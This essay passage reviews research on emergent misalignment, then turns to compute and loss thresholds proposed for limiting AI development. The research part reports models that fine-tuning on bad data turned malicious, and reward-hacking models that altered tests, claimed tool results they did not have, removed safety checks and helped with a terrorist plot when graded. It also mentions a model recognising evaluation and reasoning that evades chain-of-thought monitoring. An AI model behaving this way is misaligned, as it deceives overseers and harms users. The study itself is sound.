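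Wang and colleagues describe a simpler method used by Soligo, Turner and co-authors, who averaged a model's internal activity over misaligned answers and over aligned ones, and took the difference as a direction. Adding this direction to an ordinary model's activity made the model misaligned. Removing it made many different misaligned models behave better, which suggested that different datasets produce the same internal change.

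Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found a limit to this. Directions from models trained on medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated), but for medical advice and insecure code it was −0.04. They then tried to repair a model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction cut the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. The original datasets all consisted of advice, so they could not have revealed this limit.

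In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model read the same answers twice before any harmful fine-tuning, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious. Nadaf used the differences in the model's internal activity to identify a small set of directions. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking an equal number of random directions had no effect. Adding the identified directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

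However, blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was trained on. A model that has not learned to give bad advice has nothing to generalise, so the drop to zero does not show that these directions carry only the broad effect. Nadaf also tried to remove the tendency after training by editing the model's parameters, but it remained.

Unlike replications, these experiments showed that the change partly consists of features the model already has becoming more or less active. They also gave developers a signal to monitor. When Wang and colleagues mixed 5% bad examples into a dataset, the toxic persona feature became more active although the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only when the share of bad data reached about 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

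They also found that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to undo nearly all the misalignment in GPT-4o. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first saw a similar recovery in a Qwen model after 40 examples of safe financial advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared when the lengths matched. Domingues and colleagues also cite work in which treated models passed the standard tests but misbehaved again when a prompt resembled their training data.

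### Controlling a behaviour and explaining it

In Woodward's terms, the link between the toxic persona feature and misaligned answers is invariant under some interventions, since changing the feature changes the answers. This explains how the fine-tuned model comes to give such answers, but not why training on insecure code strengthens the feature. A model could in principle fit the same 6,000 examples by learning to write insecure code and changing nothing else.

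Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn many characters from their pretraining text. A malicious or sarcastic character is more likely to give bad advice, so training on a dataset of bad advice can lower the loss by strengthening that character. This also strengthens the character's other habits. When they trained reasoning models to give wrong answers, some of the models' chains of thought mentioned such a character, including a "bad boy persona".

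Models can also generalise this way from training that involves no bad behaviour. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a model that learned to call birds by their nineteenth-century names and then also expressed nineteenth-century views about women. If models generally infer who would have written their training text, that would explain both this result and emergent misalignment.

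Li and colleagues object to the idea that the model takes on an evil persona. In their experiments, fine-tuned models gave worse answers the closer a question was to the training data, with closeness measured by the original model's internal activity. Models that were only told to be evil showed no such consistent trend. This is good evidence against a complete change of character, but it is less of a problem for Wang and colleagues, who found different mixtures of features after different kinds of training and could allow a persona to be stronger in some contexts than others.

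The persona account leaves open why training doesn't settle on the narrow solution. Evans suggested in a 2025 talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, that training rewards malice in one area and nothing pushes the model to stay aligned elsewhere. That would explain why nothing stops the change from spreading, but not why it spreads. According to Zhang and colleagues, Soligo and co-authors showed that training reaches the general solution more easily than the narrow one. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises an argument that the general solution is also more stable and has a lower loss. Zhang and colleagues tried a few learning-rate schedules on one model and found none that fitted the training data equally well with much less misalignment, though these are a small part of what could be tried.

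If that argument is right, adding well-behaved answers on other subjects should raise the general solution's training loss and so favour the narrow one. In *Activation Oracles*, researchers mixed ordinary chat with the bad advice and saw a weak effect. This fits the prediction, but both models were small and might have shown little misalignment anyway. The account of grokking as a competition between circuits had stronger support, because it led researchers to an effect that nobody had looked for.

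The replication *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* proposes instead that fine-tuning damages the restraint models learn after pretraining. A judge found the insecure-code model's answers much more human-like than GPT-4o's. Lost restraint could help explain why even training on good chemistry answers had some effect. But jailbroken models have lost some restraint too, and they gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than the insecure-code model did. The insecure-code model also still refused many harmful requests.

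Nadaf's results also complicate the explanation based on intent. The first step of training on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the same code presented as teaching material, but ordinary chat pushed it at least as much. After training, the models trained on the teaching versions gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for the others. This smaller model did not show the contrast that had suggested an effect of intent in GPT-4o. Domingues and colleagues note that researchers have supported each explanation with different models and data, so nobody has yet tested the explanations against one another.

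### Predicting which datasets will cause it

A developer with a new dataset would like to know before training whether it will cause misalignment. Several measurements predict something close to this.

| Measurement | When it is available | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from a question to the training data (Li and colleagues) | Before fine-tuning | Which questions will get the worst answers |
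| Internal activity on each question (Zhang and colleagues) | Before fine-tuning | 20% to 50% of the variation in scores between questions |
| Direction of the first training step (Nadaf) | At the first step | Which questions' answers will shift most |
| Toxic persona feature (Wang and colleagues) | After fine-tuning | Whether a larger share of the same bad data will cause misalignment |

The first three mostly compare questions for a given dataset, whereas the developer needs to compare datasets. Li and colleagues' average correlation of −0.73 is also somewhat overstated, since they averaged the scores of up to 20 questions at a time and reported the layer of the model that worked best. They also found that changing the format of a dataset, for instance from advice to code, while keeping its content cut the misalignment rate by about half on average, so a judgement based on content alone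 will often be wrong.

Reward hacking shows how hard it is to predict the broad effects of narrow training. A model hacks its reward when it scores well without doing the task, for example by altering the tests that check its code. This resembles writing insecure code, and it can happen by accident in ordinary training. Wang and colleagues examined a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on such cheating and an o3-mini model that had learned to cheat about 80% of the time. Both scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but both were more likely to claim results from tools they could not use and to remove safety checks. The toxic persona feature was also more active in the GPT-4o model, revealing an internal change that the main test had missed.

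Later in 2025, Taylor and co-authors reported broader misalignment after models learned to cheat on harmless tasks, and MacDiarmid and co-authors reported it after reward hacking in production training. A study by Anthropic in August 2026 found a narrower effect. According to Astral Codex Ten, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the most easily cheated tasks they could find. The model cheated often, but on tasks without grading it behaved no worse than the ordinary version. It would help with a terrorist plot only if the prompt said its answer would be graded.

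Someone who knew only that insecure code causes broad misalignment would probably have expected this model to behave badly everywhere. The persona account could explain either result afterwards, one by a malicious character and the other by a character that will do anything for a grade. Predicting the result would require specifying in advance which character a dataset will strengthen. To test whether the account can do this, researchers could rank a varied set of new datasets before any fine-tuning, including some they expect to be harmless, and then train the same model on each. Until such a ranking succeeds, a developer has to fine-tune the model and test it, using some questions that resemble the training data in format and some that do not.

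## Proposed limits on AI development that rest on unexplained regularities

A developer who wrongly expects a dataset to be harmless can test the fine-tuned model and train another. A limit written into law or an industry agreement is harder to correct, because it has to cover many companies, as well as training methods not yet invented. Lawmakers have already set thresholds that assume an unexplained link between computation and ability, and in November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits that assume an unexplained link between loss and ability.

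### Thresholds set in computation

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, which applied until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use 10^26.

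Computation is convenient for lawmakers because a developer can calculate it before training starts, and nobody has to agree on what the model will be able to do. At six operations per parameter per token, a model with 200 billion parameters passes 10^25 operations after training on about 8.3 trillion tokens.

Regulators who use these thresholds assume that more computation lowers the loss and that a lower loss brings abilities that could be dangerous. If they ignore models below the threshold, they also assume that none of those models is dangerous. Scaling laws do not put an upper limit on what those models can do, because a better training recipe reaches the same loss with less computation. If better recipes cut the computation needed to a third each year, a model that once took 10^26 operations would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later.

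Something like this has happened at Anthropic. According to a note by Willison (2025), the company said in March 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26-operation model but that future models would be much bigger. Yet most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, confirmed this in December 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that he attributes it to fast progress in algorithms. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one run.

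Computation still matters, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use a lot of it. California's law counts reinforcement learning towards a model's total, but not the experiments used to develop the training method. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for the threshold to be lowered to 10^25 operations. That would cover more of today's models, but as training methods improve, capable models would fall below the new threshold too.

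The European rule depends less on the regularity, because exceeding its threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the European Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold.

### OpenAI's proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone, such as a successor to reading models' written chains of thought. He reported log-perplexity (the loss) on a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

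| Loss | Model | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Recent models | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | A model given open problems | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Future models | Further transformative abilities, not specified |

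If these losses use natural logarithms, a loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, so for a model in the middle of that last range, the next token would be about as uncertain as a coin toss.

The expected fall in loss is a short extrapolation. GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761 and an unreleased model from November had 0.732, so one more step of that size would give 0.703. The prediction about abilities is much weaker, because it does not specify which abilities will appear, and Pachocki wrote that developers might not be testing for them. He acknowledged that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at the earlier levels. He matched abilities to losses after seeing both, so the table summarises past models and is not a record of successful forecasts.

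Pachocki nevertheless had good reasons to want a measure like this. Developers can obtain the loss before reinforcement learning begins, and it might give early warning of abilities that no test covers. Ordinary benchmarks also become less useful as scores approach the maximum. Understanding AI, a newsletter, notes that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU contain errors, which makes it impossible to score much above 93% without cheating. GPT-4.1 had already scored 90.2%.

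He listed four weaknesses. Laboratories use different data, perplexity does not correspond directly to any useful task, it does not reflect gains from later training and step-by-step reasoning, and its floor is unknown. The floor greatly affects the choice of limit. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 23% of the reducible loss if the floor were 0.50, but 55% if it were 0.65. Pachocki expects smaller gains in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor, so a limit that looked cautious could be far too high or too low.

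### Whether the figures mean what they seem to

A shared limit requires scores that can be compared across companies. Microsoft showed that this is possible with a rival's cooperation when it scored its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text, with OpenAI's permission. The model got 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Both companies use the same tokenizer. For companies with different tokenizers, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman suggested reporting bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens. A loss of 0.8 per four-byte token and a loss of 1.0 per five-byte token both equal 0.29 bits per byte. This removes the effect of the tokenizer, but companies would still have to agree on a text that none of them had trained on.

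OpenAI's curve was nearly flat for years and then steep in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that this shape might be an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubted this but thought it possible, and noted that OpenAI had little held-out data. A small test set does not necessarily distort the comparison much, because every model is tested on the same text. A more serious problem would be if later training data contained more material resembling that text.

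Anthropic's figures make an artefact specific to OpenAI less likely. Its models' loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and stayed there for the next two Sonnet models. It then dropped quickly in 2026, reaching 0.237 for Fable 5.2. Anthropic uses different data and units from OpenAI to measure loss, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, but they are alike. An artefact common to both companies remains possible.

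Even if the fall in loss is real, it may not be what made the models better at mathematics. As Mowshowitz pointed out, nearly everything about AI models improves over time, so any two measures of progress will be correlated. Developers could test whether lower loss is the cause by giving base models with different losses the same later training and comparing the results, which would hold the date and most of the recipe fixed. More controlled experiments already provide some evidence that loss predicts task scores, but they cover much easier tasks than open problems in mathematics.

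### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan answered Pachocki by comparing loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

| Model | Loss | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
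| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased Anthropic model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased Anthropic model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, but reinforcement learning raised the index by 22 points. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound." A company can therefore comply with the limit and still build a more capable model than the limit was meant to allow. The same problem undermines the computation thresholds.

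Among Anthropic's models from 2026, the loss and the index move together more closely, though not perfectly. The unreleased August model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points lower on the index. The comparison between companies is rougher, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their publicly available form. This difference does not affect the comparison among OpenAI's own models, on which Kaplan's argument mainly rests.

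The relation between loss and ability also seems to change over time. According to 机器之心, the evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, without a comparable acceleration in the index. A limit based on the older relation would therefore have been wrong for the newer models.

These results are evidence against a limit based on loss alone, which Pachocki did not propose, and weaker evidence against his use of loss as a warning sign. A lower bound is useful for that purpose because an unusually low loss is a reason to test a model more carefully, even if a higher loss does not justify testing it less carefully.

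### What happens when loss becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. In *GOODHART'S LAW*, NonZeroSumJames explains that acting on a pattern puts pressure on the system and changes the conditions that produced the pattern. Until now, companies have tried to minimise loss because they want a good base model. Under a limit, they would have a reason to keep the measured loss high while making the final model as good as before.

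Kaplan gave several ways this could happen. A developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, or add a second training objective. It could also switch to a method such as text diffusion, which does not train the model directly on next-token prediction, or let the format of the test text drift from that of the training text. None of these changes would necessarily weaken the model after reinforcement learning.

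Suppose the limit is 0.70 and a base model would finish training at 0.69. If the developer stops before the learning rate has fully decayed, the model might score 0.71 and pass. The developer can then complete the decay during later training. The reported score is accurate, but it no longer has the relation to ability that it had when companies were minimising it. In Woodward's terms, the relation may be invariant when a developer adds data or computation, but not under this kind of change.

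An index of a model's abilities after training is harder to manipulate in this way. Customers do not pay for a low pretraining loss, so a company gives up almost nothing by raising it. To lower its index, the company would have to sell a worse product or misreport the results, which an auditor might catch. But the index can only be measured after the reinforcement learning that a limit might be meant to prevent, and its benchmarks will eventually stop distinguishing between strong models, as MMLU did.

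Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models and much heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in how one of them gives rewards can encourage reward hacking. Kaplan supported his warning with scores from an automated audit of four models that went through later training together. Scores for misaligned behaviour were lower for models with stronger base models: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

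This regularity is also unexplained, and it rests on only four models, which would fall into that order by chance one time in 24. Kaplan called the evidence preliminary and noted that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which could have improved its score. OpenAI, by contrast, found that models can do more without a written chain of thought as their loss falls, which makes their reasoning harder to monitor. Kaplan acknowledged this, but expects the models that do the monitoring to improve as well.

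He would keep the loss as an early warning and add an index of abilities, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators inside each company would check the results on unreleased models. Several measures are harder to satisfy than one, whether by accident or on purpose, but someone still has to decide what level of each is too high.

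### Trends plotted against the calendar

Much of the argument for slowing development relies on graphs of AI progress over time. METR's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. For years it doubled about every seven months, growing a little more than threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the recent rate at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Over two years, that would be a 100-fold increase instead of the 11-fold increase expected at the old rate.

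Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* found a similar change in the best score on its index, which rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found an acceleration of only 40% on METR's measure, starting in October 2024, whereas a change from threefold to tenfold a year roughly doubles the growth rate. The LessWrong post used a revised version of METR's test with more long tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

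The measurements have become less precise as models have improved. Understanding AI reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. At the old rate of doubling, models would take more than two years to cross that range. The acceleration may also be limited to fewer fields than it appears. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that the available measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and reinforcement learning works well.

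Gregory Lewis, in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, makes the more basic objection that benchmark scores may rank models without measuring how much better one is than another. Suppose an index rises from 100 to 116 over two years, then to 146 over the next two. If each point above 116 represents half as much real improvement as a point below it, progress did not speed up, though the models' ranking is the same as if all points were equal.

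This objection is more serious for forecasts than for limits. A rule that no company may exceed 150 points requires only that the models be ranked in the correct order, while a prediction that companies will reach 150 points next summer also requires the correct rate of progress.

A model's release date can be a useful predictor of its scores without being a cause of them. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of forecasting scores, some from computation and some from release date. The release date stands in for causes that include spending, chips, data, algorithms, the number of researchers and, increasingly, the help that researchers get from AI. A policy to slow development is meant to change some of these causes, so the past trend gives an estimate of what would happen without the policy but very little information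 about the policy's effect.

Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. If progress depends mainly on pretraining, the model's abilities might arrive six weeks later. If Anthropic used its staff and computers to improve reinforcement learning in the meantime, the delay in abilities might be much shorter. A straight line fitted to earlier release dates is consistent with both possibilities.

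A hypothesis about why a trend holds can change the forecast even when the fitted trend stays the same. The LessWrong post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, because companies could not keep raising the share of computation they spend on reinforcement learning once that share was large. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that models were still improving quickly and were becoming harder to measure, so any slowdown was not yet obvious.

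### How much evidence a limit needs

Someone could accept all these criticisms and still support a limit. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot decide whether to accept a hypothesis from the evidence alone. No hypothesis is certain, so they have to judge whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. A manufacturer needs much more evidence to conclude that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than to conclude that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the chance of such mistakes inductive risk.

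Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists need only report probabilities and leave the decision to others. Rudner had anticipated this objection and argued that settling on a probability also means accepting a claim on incomplete evidence. Heather Douglas later extended the argument to decisions made during research. In one of her examples, groups of pathologists counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides of rat livers from a dioxin study. How they classified borderline slides affected how dangerous dioxin seemed. Similarly, the choice of text used to measure loss could affect whether a model exceeds a limit.

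Applied to AI, the argument implies that a precautionary limit can be reasonable even if the regularity behind it is too weak for a forecast. A limit is worth imposing, on a simple calculation, if

p·q·H > C

where p is the chance that crossing it leads to serious harm, q is the chance that the limit would prevent that harm, H is the size of the harm and C is the cost of the limit. Suppose the harm is 1,000 in some unit and the limit costs 20. If there is only a 10% chance that a loss below 0.70 brings a dangerous ability, a forecaster would not predict one. But the limit would still be worthwhile if it had more than a 20% chance of preventing the harm. A duty to notify a regulator, costing 0.1, would be worthwhile if that chance were above 0.1%.

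A weak regularity may be enough to justify requiring reporting or extra tests, but not stopping a training run. The existing computation thresholds mostly require reporting or extra tests, which makes their poor match with models' abilities easier to defend.

In this calculation, severe harm makes a small p matter more but does not raise q. If companies can keep the measured loss above the limit, or reach the same abilities through reinforcement learning, the limit may prevent very little. Kaplan's strongest objections concern q, so pointing to the danger of advanced AI does not answer them. Douglas similarly argued that the consequences of an error can affect how much evidence people demand but cannot count as evidence. The danger of an ability is therefore no reason to believe that it will appear at a loss of 0.70.

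Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, apply this reasoning to a limit on the computation that companies spend improving AI. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress, partly because companies would relabel their activities to escape the limit. They still reject the safest definition by that standard, which would cover everything an AI company does. It would stop companies from using their remaining computers for safety research, and it would restrict outside access to models, which spreads information about what the models can do.

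### What a badly founded limit costs

Their exception suggests the main reply to the argument from inductive risk, which is that unnecessary restriction is also an error and its harms should be weighed too. A limit can delay useful medicines or software. It can also give false reassurance if regulators watch models trained with more than 10^26 operations while more capable ones appear below that threshold. If Kaplan is right about reinforcement learning, a limit on pretraining loss could even make models more dangerous.

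Opponents of limits often add that companies elsewhere would overtake those that slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. On this account, limits on computation in the United States would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Delaying the release of finished models would reduce the lead less, because Chinese developers would also have to wait for new models to learn from. American companies and their investors would lose money in either case.

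That estimate weakens the objection but does not remove it. The gap of six or seven months comes from a period when American companies were developing AI as fast as they could. If they slowed down, Chinese developers might put more effort into their own research instead of following, and the estimate would then be a poor guide to the size of the gap.
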